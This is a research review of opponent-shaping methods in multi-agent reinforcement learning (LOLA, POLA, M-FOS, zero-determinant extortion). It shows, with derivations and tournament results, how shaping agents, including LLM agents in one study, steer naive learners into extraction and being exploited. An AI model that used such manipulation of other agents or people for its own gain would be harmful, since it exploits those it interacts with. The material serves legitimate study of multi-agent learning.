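# How opponent-shaping agents exploit naive gradient learners, and when they cooperate instead

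## Naive learners, shaping agents and the games they play

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies programs that learn by trial and error alongside other programs doing the same. Each program, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and changes that policy over time to raise its own score. An ordinary learning agent adapts to whatever the other players currently do. An opponent-shaping agent also accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other players learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed what they believed to be the first method of this kind. The "opponents" need not be enemies, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a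 plain-language account of later work, suggests "co-player" as a milder term.

Much of the evidence comes from pairing a naive learner with a shaper. A naive learner takes a gradient step on its own return after each match, treating the other player's policy as fixed. A shaper chooses its policies to influence how the other player learns. A match is one play of a repeated game between updates (also called an "episode"), and a lifetime is the run of matches over which the learner keeps learning (a "trial" or "meta-episode" in some papers). In symmetric games, shapers often finish a lifetime far ahead of naive learners, but two shapers that meet each other can settle into steady cooperation.

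### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use payoffs that can be read as years in prison with a minus sign. In game theorists' notation, each player gets R = −1 if both cooperate and P = −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 0 and the cooperator gets S = −3.

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players meet round after round and see each other's past moves, so a player can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The best-known policy that does this is tit-for-tat,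 which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues point out that the endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In another, both play tit-for-tat and each earns −1 a round. Two agents can therefore keep cooperating once they have started, but simple learning agents rarely reach that point.

To keep the repeated game tractable, researchers often give each agent a memory-one policy, which chooses the next action from the previous joint action only. Five numbers describe such a policy completely:

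- the probability of cooperating in the first round;
- the probability of cooperating after both players cooperated;
- the probability after the agent cooperated and the other defected;
- the probability after the agent defected and the other cooperated;
- the probability after both defected.

In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Foerster and colleagues defend the restriction by citing William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the whole game to be memory-one.

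An agent also needs a single number to improve. The usual choice is the discounted value, which adds up the payoffs of all rounds but gives later ones less weight. In normalised form it is

V = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the payoffs round by round and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ) keeps V on the same scale as the payoffs, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth −1. Most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments set γ to 0.96, at which the first 25 rounds carry about 64% of the weight.

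If both players use memory-one policies, we can compute V without playing the game. The policies turn the game into a Markov chain, in which the probability of each of the four joint outcomes depends only on the present outcome. Let p₀ hold the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, M the probabilities of moving from each outcome to each of the four in the next round, and r the agent's payoff in each outcome. Then V = (1 − γ) p₀ᵀ(I − γM)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. V is a smooth function of the policies' ten probabilities, five for each player, and an agent that knows both policies can compute exactly how V would change if it altered any of its own five.

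### The naive update

A naive learner uses that slope and nothing else. Write θ for the learner's parameters, usually the log-odds of its five probabilities, and φ for the other player's. After match k the learner sets

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α ∇θ V(θₖ, φₖ),

that is, new parameters equal old parameters plus the step size α times the gradient of the learner's own value, with the other policy held at φₖ. Where the value has no closed form, the learner estimates the gradient from matches it has played. The common tool for this is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

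A learner that treats the other player as fixed still takes that player's reactions within a match into account. If φₖ is tit-for-tat, the formula for V already includes the punishment that follows a defection, and the gradient points towards cooperation. But the formula leaves out any change in φ between matches, so the learner can't account for the possibility that the other player is using its current policy to steer the learner, or will switch policies once the learner has changed its own. Each gradient step also improves the learner's reply to φₖ, but does not necessarily reach the best one.

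Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. With payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A learner can recover that loss only through the other player's later moves. Suppose the other player responds only to the learner's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by d after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating now then adds 0.96 × 2 × d to the learner's expected return from the next round, which exceeds the loss only if d is above about 0.52. Randomly drawn policies have an average d of zero and seldom reach that threshold, so from most starting points both gradients point towards defection. As both players cooperate less in every situation, d shrinks too, and any small initial reward for cooperation disappears.

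The experimental results closely match this reasoning. Across 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners finished at an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the mutual-defection payoff. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figure for its own pairs of naive learners.

### Two families of shapers

The older family of shapers differentiates through the learner's next update. A LOLA agent (Foerster et al.) computes the step a naive learner is about to take, evaluates its own return after that step, and shifts its policy in the direction that makes the step more beneficial to itself. The agent needs to know the learner's payoffs and either the learner's parameters or an estimate of them, and it accounts for only a short stretch of the learner's future updates.

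Agents in the newer family learn to shape by playing many complete lifetimes against a learner. The standard example is M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), by Lu and colleagues. It treats each lifetime as a "meta-game", in which a move is the choice of a policy for the next match and the reward is the shaper's return in that match. A neural network, the meta-policy, chooses the moves.

1. Reset both agents. The shaper and the learner each start a new lifetime with a fresh policy, which in the small games is random.
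2. Play a match between the two current policies and record the shaper's return.
3. Let the learner update. A naive learner takes its gradient step against the policy it has just faced.
4. Let the shaper pick its next policy. In the small games the meta-policy reads the five probabilities that each side used in the last match and outputs five new ones for the shaper.
5. Go back to step 2 until the lifetime is over.
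6. Improve the shaper. A general-purpose optimiser changes the weights of the meta-policy so as to raise the total return over the lifetime, and training starts again at step 1.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because both sides base their next policies on the same last pair. The learner therefore enters each match adapted to the policy it faced before, while the shaper may already have moved to a different one. The shaper is also not limited to small gradient steps like the learner's, so its meta-policy can change from near tit-for-tat to near-constant defection between consecutive matches.

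Shaping comes from step 6, where the optimiser works on the return of the entire lifetime. A meta-policy that gives up points in the early matches can therefore still do well in training if the learner's later behaviour makes up for the loss. The optimiser needs no derivative of the learner's update and no model of the learning rule. Lu and colleagues used both PPO and a genetic algorithm (which keeps and mutates the best-performing networks) and reported the better of the two results. In the small games, M-FOS has a considerable advantage because it observes the learner's policy directly. In larger games, where a policy is itself a neural network, the meta-policy takes the record of past play as input and passes a summary to a second network that chooses the moves.

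Several later methods keep the outer loop and change what happens inside a lifetime. SHAPER (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) carries a recurrent memory through all the matches of a lifetime and observes only its own history of play. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an update rule called DUOS. After each match of a small game, a network takes the agent's own payoffs and its record of the match, then outputs a limited change to the policy's log-odds in each of the five situations. The rule is frozen after training, but the policy it updates starts afresh in every lifetime and changes from match to match. DUOS cannot jump to any policy at will, so it has to shape its opponent through the way it learns.

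The same division between fast learner and slow shaper applies to language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), both players are language models whose prompt contains a description of the game and the most recent joint action, so they are roughly memory-one players. The naive learner updates its parameters by PPO after every 20-round match, while the shaper updates only at the end of a lifetime, which spans several of the learner's updates.

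### The other games

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The game is zero-sum, so the players can't gain by cooperating. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0. If one player predictably favors heads or tails, the other can exploit it. Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners do not settle at the equilibrium but drift into nearly deterministic policies, with payoffs that average zero but vary widely.

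In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves does best, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the two stable outcomes of a single round, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver wants the other to swerve.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, and both do better with the stag. But hunting stag is risky, because a hunter who does it alone gets the lowest payoff. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect.

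The exact numbers differ between studies, sometimes widely. In the table, the first payoff belongs to the player whose action comes first.

| Game | Outcome | Lu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate | −1, −1 | 3, 3 |
| | defect against cooperate | 0, −3 | 5, 0 |
| | both defect | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies | winner against loser | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
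| Chicken | both swerve | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| | straight against swerve | +1, −1 | 4, 1 |
| | both straight | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | both stag | not played | 4, 4 |
| | hare against stag | not played | 3, 0 |
| | both hare | not played | 2, 2 |

The choice of payoffs changes Chicken most. When a crash scores −100, going straight in a single round is the better choice only if the other player swerves with a probability above 99%. With the payoffs of Lee and colleagues, the threshold is 50%, and against a driver who is certain to go straight, crashing scores only one point less than swerving. Stag Hunt also varies. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), a lone stag hunter gets −10 and two hare hunters get 1 each, so hunting stag is better only if the other player does so with a probability above 11/12. Under the milder payoffs in the table, the threshold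 is two thirds.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma also differ slightly between versions. In Lu and colleagues' version, the drop from mutual cooperation to mutual defection is the same size as the drop from mutual defection to cooperating with a defector. In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second drop is only half the first, so the learner loses relatively less by being exploited.

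The Coin Game extends the prisoner's dilemma over many moves. A red and a blue player walk around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Two players who grab every coin within reach earn nothing on average, because each gains a point for every coin it takes and loses two for roughly half of the coins the other takes. No single action counts as defecting, so an agent has to infer the other's policy from its movements and pickups.

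The game has more than one version. Foerster and colleagues place a single coin of random colour on the grid and replace it after each pickup. Lee and colleagues keep one coin of each colour on a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around. Players and coins may share a cell. If both players collect the same coin, each gets the point, but the coin's owner also loses 2 points. An episode lasts 16 steps, 15 of which carry rewards. The naive learner in this game is a neural network trained with PPO between episodes.

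### Lopsidedness, extraction and harm

A shaper can finish ahead with quite different results for the learner. An outcome is lopsided if the shaper earns clearly more than the learner in a game with symmetric prospects. A lopsided outcome is extraction if the shaper also earns more, and the learner less, than each would under mutual cooperation. In a zero-sum game, the comparison is with the value of the game instead. Whether or not the outcome is lopsided or extractive, the shaper harms the learner if the learner earns less than it would have against another naive learner.

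In a prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation give each player −1 and mutual defection give each −2, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If a shaper and a naive learner both cooperate in three rounds and only the shaper defects in a fourth, the shaper averages −0.75 and the learner −1.5. This is extraction, because the learner gets less than the −1 of mutual cooperation and the shaper gets more. The shaper takes most of the gain from cooperation, but the learner still does better than the −2 of mutual defection and the −1.98 it could expect against another naive learner.

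In experiments, shaping agents have both helped and harmed naive learners. When Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA with a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The result mildly favored LOLA, but LOLA earned less than it would have from mutual cooperation, and the learner earned about 0.45 more per round than the −1.99 that two naive learners got in the same experiment. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner's −2.14. This was extraction, since M-FOS earned more than mutual cooperation would have given it, and it also harmed the learner, which would have averaged at least −2 by always defecting. The learner must have spent part of its lifetime cooperating while M-FOS defected.

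Whether a shaper harms a naive learner depends on how much that learner would have earned against another naive learner, which varies by game. Two naive learners do so badly in the prisoner's dilemma that a shaper can exploit one heavily before leaving it worse off. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, two naive learners average about 0, the payoff when both swerve, so a learner that a shaper teaches to yield every time earns one point less per round than it would with another naive learner.

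### The two head-to-head comparisons

Most of the numbers for comparing shapers across games come from two sets of experiments. Lu and colleagues ran a round robin in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken among four methods: M-FOS, the naive learner, LOLA, and M-MAML, a baseline that learns only a good starting policy and then updates naively. They compute the exact value of each pair of policies instead of sampling play, and a lifetime has 100 updates. All the learning agents except M-MAML start from random policies. The discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.96, and the naive learner's step size is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken and 0.1 in matching pennies. M-FOS trains against the same opponent it faces in the results, so its scores show what a shaper can achieve after ample practice against that learning rule. A separate comparison in the Coin Game uses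 lifetimes of 16 matches of 16 steps.

The tournament in a November 2026 preprint by Lee and colleagues is closer to actual play. In the four small games, every pairing plays 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match, and the score is the undiscounted average reward per round. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. DUOS, M-FOS, SHAPER and the naive learner play all five games. Two look-ahead methods that estimate the opponent's policy from its observed actions, LOLA-OM and a variant of the related method POLA, play the four small ones, and a few other methods appear in some of the games. M-FOS and SHAPER have trained only against naive learners, so their results against the other methods show how an agent that specializes in exploiting naive learners performs against unfamiliar opponents.

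The naive learner in this tournament still takes an exact gradient step after each match, and it learns faster than any naive learner DUOS trained against. It receives the other player's policy after the match to compute this step, or a memory-one approximation of that policy if the opponent has a longer memory. M-FOS also receives the opponent's policy, while SHAPER uses its own history of play and DUOS uses its own payoffs and the match record. LOLA-OM and the POLA variant have access to both players' payoffs and assume that every opponent is a naive learner, which is false in most of their pairings.

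## Shaping by looking ahead at the learner's next update

LOLA changes what an agent tries to maximise. Alongside the learner's value V(θ, φ), let W(θ, φ) be the shaper's value under the same pair of policies. A naive agent in the shaper's place would follow the slope of W at the learner's present policy. A LOLA agent follows the slope of

W(θ + Δθ, φ), where Δθ = η ∇θ V(θ, φ).

This is the shaper's value after the learner has taken one naive step, where η is the step size the shaper assumes the learner uses. The learner computes its step against the shaper's current policy, so Δθ depends on φ, and the shaper can change the step by changing its own policy.

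For small steps, Foerster and colleagues replace this objective by its first-order expansion, W(θ, φ) + Δθᵀ∇θW(θ, φ). Its derivative with respect to φ has three parts:

- the ordinary gradient, ∇φW;
- an anticipation term, (∇φ∇θW)Δθ, which adapts the shaper's policy to where the learner is heading;
- a shaping term, η(∇φ∇θV)∇θW, which changes where the learner is heading.

Foerster and colleagues drop the anticipation term and leave its effect to future work. With δ as the shaper's own step size, the LOLA update is

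φ ← φ + δ[∇φW + η(∇φ∇θV)∇θW].

The older LookAhead method keeps the anticipation term but has no shaping term. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LookAhead leads to unconditional defection. Predicting the other player's step is therefore not enough to produce reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the shaping term does in the prisoner's dilemma

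We can see the effect in a simplified game. Suppose the learner cooperates with a constant probability q, while the shaper cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperated and b after it defected. With payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3, and ignoring the first round and discounting, the averages are

V = −2 − q + 2[b + (a − b)q] for the learner, and
W = −2 + 2q − [b + (a − b)q] for the shaper.

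The shaper's ordinary gradient is −q for a and −(1 − q) for b, so without shaping, both probabilities fall and the shaper moves towards always defecting.

The learner's slope in q is −1 + 2(a − b), so cooperation becomes more attractive to the learner as a rises and less attractive as b rises. The shaper gains 2 − (a − b), which is at least 1, per unit increase in q. The shaping term therefore adds 2η[2 − (a − b)] to the slope for a and subtracts it from the slope for b. As a result, b always falls, but a rises if 2η[2 − (a − b)] is greater than q. Once a exceeds b by more than 1/2, the learner's own gradient points towards cooperation.

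The shaper's behavior depends heavily on the assumed step size, η. If a and b start out equal and q is one half, a rises only if η is above 1/8. Below that, the shaper expects too little change in the learner to make up for the payoff it gives up by rewarding the learner. When the policies are expressed in log-odds, the threshold is different, and the shaping term weakens as the learner's policy becomes nearly deterministic. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found the same dependence in experiments. Every method it compared ended in mutual defection when the assumed step size, which it calls the look-ahead rate, was low.

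### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained two LOLA agents together in 50 runs with exact gradients. The agents played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. When they had to estimate their gradients from batches of 4,000 sampled matches, they played tit-for-tat in 66% of cases and averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, around 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to around 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its observed actions.

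LOLA also played in a round robin with four older learning algorithms: two forms of Q-learning, policy hill-climbing, and WoLF ("win or learn fast"). Each pair played 1,000 matches of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA with a naive learner in a separate experiment, which tested whether agents have a reason to adopt LOLA and whether a more elaborate method can exploit it. Because the payoffs are additive, LOLA's payoff of −1.28 and the learner's −1.54 imply that LOLA cooperated about 55% of the time and the learner about 63%, with early rounds weighted more heavily. LOLA's lead came from a fairly small difference in cooperation, and both players defected often.

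Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each per round, so a naive learner facing LOLA could gain 0.50 a round by switching to LOLA itself. A naive learner facing another naive learner could gain 0.71 by switching. Foerster and colleagues therefore call LOLA dominant over naive learning in this game.

Second-order LOLA models its opponent as a LOLA agent. Against a real LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 and its opponent earned −1.14, so the extra reasoning brought no advantage. Against a naive learner, which it models incorrectly, both sides earned −1.46, so it had none of the lead that ordinary LOLA has over a naive learner.

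### Later measurements

Two later sets of experiments again paired LOLA with a naive learner. In one, Lu and colleagues came within 0.02 of the original result for both players. Their paper and the original share an author, Jakob Foerster, so the replication is not fully independent.

In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, LOLA-OM fits a model of the learner's policy, taking 50 fitting steps after the first match and one after each later match. It otherwise models the learner accurately, because it assumes the same step size the learner uses. Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their code by running two exact LOLA agents with the original payoffs, and got −1.04, compared with −1.06 in the 2017 paper.

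| Experiment | Shaper | Shaper earns | Naive learner earns | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1 | −2 |
| Foerster and colleagues | second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.46 | −1 | −2 |
| Lu and colleagues | LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1 | −2 |
| Lee and colleagues | LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 3 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | POLA variant | 3.75 | 1.26 | 3 | 1 |

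In all three LOLA results, LOLA earns more than the learner, both earn much more than naive learners do when they play each other, and neither earns as much as it would from mutual cooperation. These outcomes are unequal, but they are not extraction. In the 2026 tournament, LOLA-OM's lead of 0.30 means that it defected alone in about six more rounds per hundred than the learner did.

### Is LOLA held back by its short horizon?

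M-FOS averaged −0.51 against the naive learner, while LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same learner. Lu and colleagues point out that LOLA did worse even though it had a perfect model of the learner's update. They suspect this is because LOLA is "myopic" and accounts for only one learning step, while M-FOS accounts for returns far into the future.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the horizon. M-FOS's freedom to jump between policies, or its long training against this kind of learner, could also explain part of the gap.

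Another test by Lu and colleagues suggests that the horizon is not the whole explanation. They trained M-FOS against a learner that is given M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before each match. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Such a learner's behaviour depends mostly on the policy it is about to face, so planning many updates ahead helps a shaper little. The shaper mainly needs to find a policy whose best reply benefits the shaper. An ordinary naive learner changes much less in one update, so a longer horizon may help more against it.

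### POLA: the same horizon with a stronger optimiser

POLA (proximal LOLA) gives more direct evidence, because it also looks only one update ahead. Zhao and colleagues designed it to fix a different weakness in LOLA, which is that its gradient steps depend on how a policy is parameterised as well as on how it behaves. They gave two neural networks different weights but identical behaviour, and after one LOLA update the networks behaved very differently from each other. When they re-expressed the five log-odds of a memory-one policy in a different coordinate system, LOLA stopped finding tit-for-tat.

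POLA replaces the gradient step with a proximal problem, which means that the agent looks for the policy with the best objective after subtracting a penalty for moving away from its present policy:

φ′ = the φ″ that maximises W(θ + Δθ(φ″), φ″) − βD(φ, φ″).

D measures how differently the old and new policies behave, and β sets the weight of the penalty. LOLA is a crude version of this that uses first-order approximations to the objectives and penalizes the distance between parameters instead. In outer POLA, the practical version for small games, the agent predicts one gradient step by the learner, adjusts its own candidate policy, and repeats the process until the candidate stops changing.

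Zhao and colleagues wanted more reliable cooperation. In 20 runs per setting, outer POLA learned tit-for-tat with neural-network policies in games where LOLA often failed to, and kept most of its performance in the altered coordinates. Their main experiments pair POLA agents with each other or test them against a player that always defects.

In Lee and colleagues' tournament, their variant of POLA earned 3.75 against a naive learner, which earned 1.26. This is extraction, because the shaper earned more than the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation, while the learner earned only slightly more than the 1 point from mutual defection. It is unclear whether POLA also harmed the learner, because Lee and colleagues report the result for two naive learners playing each other only on a normalised scale.

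The comparison with LOLA-OM is fairly like-for-like, because in this game both methods assume the same learning rule and step size, use the same discount factor, and fit their opponent models with the same settings. LOLA-OM then takes one step of size 1, while the POLA variant takes up to 5,000 smaller steps on its proximal problem. So a shaper that looks only one update ahead can still exploit its opponent, and can achieve more than LOLA's modest lead.

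A likely reason is that POLA's objective requires the same policy to move the learner towards cooperation and then earn a high return from the updated learner. A thorough search can find a policy that rewards cooperation just enough to do both. A single gradient step from a random policy improves the objective but may still end far from such a policy.

But we cannot determine from the tournament how much of the difference comes from more thorough optimisation. The POLA variant also penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, and it may change its policy more between matches than LOLA-OM does. Lee and colleagues did not vary the number of optimisation steps while keeping everything else fixed, and they tested only one set of payoffs and one fast naive learner. Their code for the underlying outer POLA method matches that of Zhao and colleagues almost exactly, so an error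 there is unlikely to explain the result.

POLA did well against the naive learner but not against the other opponents. It averaged 1.79 across the prisoner's dilemma tournament, below LOLA-OM's 1.96. When the two played each other, POLA scored 1.39 and LOLA-OM 1.34, not far above the payoff for mutual defection. Each was trying to shape its opponent on the false assumption that the opponent was a naive learner.

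### The "arrogant" shaper

Willi and colleagues call LOLA agents "arrogant" because they assume that they can shape the other player without adapting to being shaped themselves. This assumption holds against a naive learner but not against another LOLA agent.

The Tandem game shows how this can go wrong. One player chooses a number x to minimise (x + y)² − 2x, and the other chooses y to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. Two naive learners stop when x + y = 1, where their losses average zero. This is a stable fixed point, meaning roughly that naive learners return to it after a small disturbance. Two LOLA players at the same point each expect the other to respond to an increase by lowering its number, so both raise their own. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, they settle at a total of about 1.31, where their losses average about 0.41, which is worse than if neither had tried to shape the other.

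Alistair Letcher and colleagues proposed Stable Opponent Shaping in 2019 to address the failure to stay at such points. According to Willi and colleagues, it makes ad hoc corrections to the LOLA update that guarantee convergence to stable fixed points. It still relies on the false assumption about the opponent, and they found that, like LOLA, it mostly failed to converge in matching pennies at high look-ahead rates.

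COLA (consistent LOLA) tackles the false assumption itself. It looks for two update rules, f for the first player and g for the second, each based on a correct prediction of the other. The first player's update f must be the gradient step it would take if it expected the second to move by g, and g must be the step the second would take if it expected the first to move by f. Willi and colleagues train a pair of neural networks to minimize the mismatch in these two conditions. Another way to try to correct the assumption is to stack models, with second-order LOLA predicting a LOLA agent, third-order LOLA predicting a second-order one, and so on, but this sequence does not always converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the updates roughly double with each additional order.

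In the prisoner's dilemma at a high look-ahead rate, two COLA agents learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff, while the stacked versions of LOLA diverged. COLA was still far from satisfying its two conditions in this game, but its mismatch was much smaller than that of the stacked versions.

COLA did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that fully consistent update rules can still leave the stable fixed points of the Tandem game, and their trained agents did so too. Correcting LOLA's inconsistent assumptions is therefore not enough to prevent this, although earlier work had suggested that they were the cause.

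None of this explains why LOLA gains so little from a naive learner, since in that pairing LOLA is right to assume that its opponent is naive. A COLA agent would have the wrong model of a naive learner, because its update rule assumes that the opponent is also shaping. Willi and colleagues trained and used their update rules in pairs, so their results do not show how COLA would fare against a naive learner.

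## Extortion by a fixed policy in the prisoner's dilemma

LOLA and POLA revise their policies after every match, but a shaper can also take most of the gain from cooperation with a single fixed policy, as long as cooperating raises the learner's payoff and raises the shaper's by more. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such policies exist and can be based on only the previous round. This contradicted the general assumption that no simple ultimatum could win one player an unfair share.

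### A worked example

Take the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. This is the earlier game with 2 points added to every payoff, so cooperating still costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability

- 0.8 after both players cooperated;
- 0.3 after the shaper cooperated and the learner defected;
- 0.5 after the shaper defected and the learner cooperated;
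- 0 after both defected.

These numbers come from a rule that starts the shaper's probability of cooperating at 0, then adds 0.5 if the learner cooperated in the previous round and 0.3 if the shaper did.

Let q be the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates and u the share in which the shaper does. Over a long game the rule gives u = 0.5q + 0.3u, so u = 5q/7. Each player receives 2 points when the other cooperates and pays 1 when it cooperates itself, so the average payoffs are

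V = 2u − q = 3q/7 for the learner, and
W = 2q − u = 9q/7 for the shaper.

The shaper earns three times as much as the learner, whatever the learner does. If the learner always cooperates, the learner earns about 0.43 and the shaper about 1.29, because the shaper still defects in two rounds out of seven. If the learner always defects, it earns 0 in the long run, because the shaper never cooperates again after the first round of mutual defection. The learner's payoff depends only on how often it cooperates, so full cooperation is its best reply.

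By cooperating less, the learner could make the shaper lose three points for every point the learner gave up. But this helps the learner only if the shaper then offers better terms, and a shaper with a fixed policy never does. Press and Dyson conclude that an "evolutionary" player, one that only adapts to raise its own score, does best to give in to the extortion. Lu and colleagues point out that a player aware that its opponent can change policy could in principle resist by punishing the extortion. A naive learner has no reason to do this because it treats the other policy as fixed.

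The outcome is extraction, since the extorted learner gets 0.43 and mutual cooperation would give each player 1. The learner still does better than it would against another naive learner, where both would end up close to 0 on this scale.

### The general formula

Game theorists call these policies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that vanishes in Press and Dyson's proof. The extortionate ones enforce

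W − P = χ(V − P),

where the ratio χ is at least 1. The shaper's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times the learner's. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give the cooperation probabilities in terms of χ and a scale, written here as c:

- after both cooperated, 1 − c(χ − 1)(R − P)/(P − S);
- after only the shaper cooperated, 1 − c[1 + χ(T − P)/(P − S)];
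- after only the learner cooperated, c[χ + (T − P)/(P − S)];
- after both defected, 0.

The scale must be above 0 and at most (P − S)/[(P − S) + χ(T − P)], or some probabilities would fall below 0. With the example payoffs, a ratio of 3 allows a scale of up to 1/7, and a scale of 0.1 gives the four probabilities above. A ratio of 1 with a scale of 1/3 gives tit-for-tat, the fair member of the same family. The scale sets how quickly the shaper reacts to the learner's moves and has no effect on long-run payoffs.

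### Why gradient ascent leads to cooperation

Against an extortion policy, a naive learner's small gradient steps lead it to cooperate more. In the example, a step can raise V only by raising q, and the shaper gains three points for each point the learner gains.

This holds even for a learner that currently always defects. Suppose it cooperates once. It loses 1 point in that round, and the shaper then cooperates with probability 0.5. Each time the shaper cooperates, it does so again in the next round with probability 0.3. The learner can expect 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, of a round of cooperation in return, worth 10/7 points, for a net gain of 3/7. The gradient points away from defection from the start, although a learner that represents its policy in log-odds moves slowly while it is nearly certain to defect.

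The learner assumes that the other player's policy will not change, which is correct here because the shaper's policy is fixed. Predicting the shaper's next policy more accurately would therefore not help the learner, which loses out because of the payoffs available to it against that policy.

The ratio involves a trade-off. With these payoffs, a learner that always cooperates earns 3/(1 + 2χ) and the shaper earns χ times that:

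| Ratio χ | Learner earns | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.48 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.50 |

The learner's column also shows how much the learner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting. At a ratio of 10, this incentive is a seventh of what it is under tit-for-tat, so a learner with the same step size generally takes longer to start cooperating, and the shaper earns little in the meantime. Most of the shaper's gain comes at low ratios, since raising the ratio from 3 to 30 adds only 0.19. A shaper that counts its returns over the learner's whole lifetime therefore has good reason to choose a ratio well below the highest one.

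### The fixed-policy ceiling

The limit of 1.5 in the table applies to every fixed policy, including those with long memories. The derivation below is our own and uses only the payoffs.

A learner that always defects gets T or P in every round, so it can secure at least P against any policy. A learner that has reached its best reply therefore earns at least P. For any given learner's payoff below R, the shaper earns most when the learner always cooperates and the shaper defects in some share s of the rounds. (This relies on the usual condition that 2R is greater than T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other.) The payoffs are then

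V = R − s(R − S) and W = R + s(T − R).

For V to be at least P, s can be at most (R − P)/(R − S). Putting this into W gives the ceiling

R + (T − R)(R − P)/(R − S).

The ceiling is 1.5 for payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It is −0.5 for payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and about 4.33 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Discounting does not raise it, because the learner can secure P in each round. The POLA variant earned 3.75 in the tournament by Lee and colleagues, which is below the ceiling for that game, so a fixed policy could in principle have earned as much.

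At the shaper's payoff ceiling, the learner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the shaper must accept a slightly lower payoff to give the learner a reliable incentive to cooperate. To exceed the ceiling, the shaper must exploit the learner before it reaches its best reply, for example by changing policy between matches.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limitation in general terms. If a shaper cannot adapt within a lifetime, the other player can learn the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the shaper can then do no better than play all three moves equally often. A fixed policy works better in the prisoner's dilemma because the learner's best response can also benefit the shaper.

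### M-FOS against a best-responding opponent

Lu and colleagues' experiment with a best-responding opponent comes close to this situation, because M-FOS gains little by switching policies if the opponent adapts to each new one before the match. M-FOS averages −0.71, which is better than the −1 of mutual cooperation but below the ceiling of −0.5.

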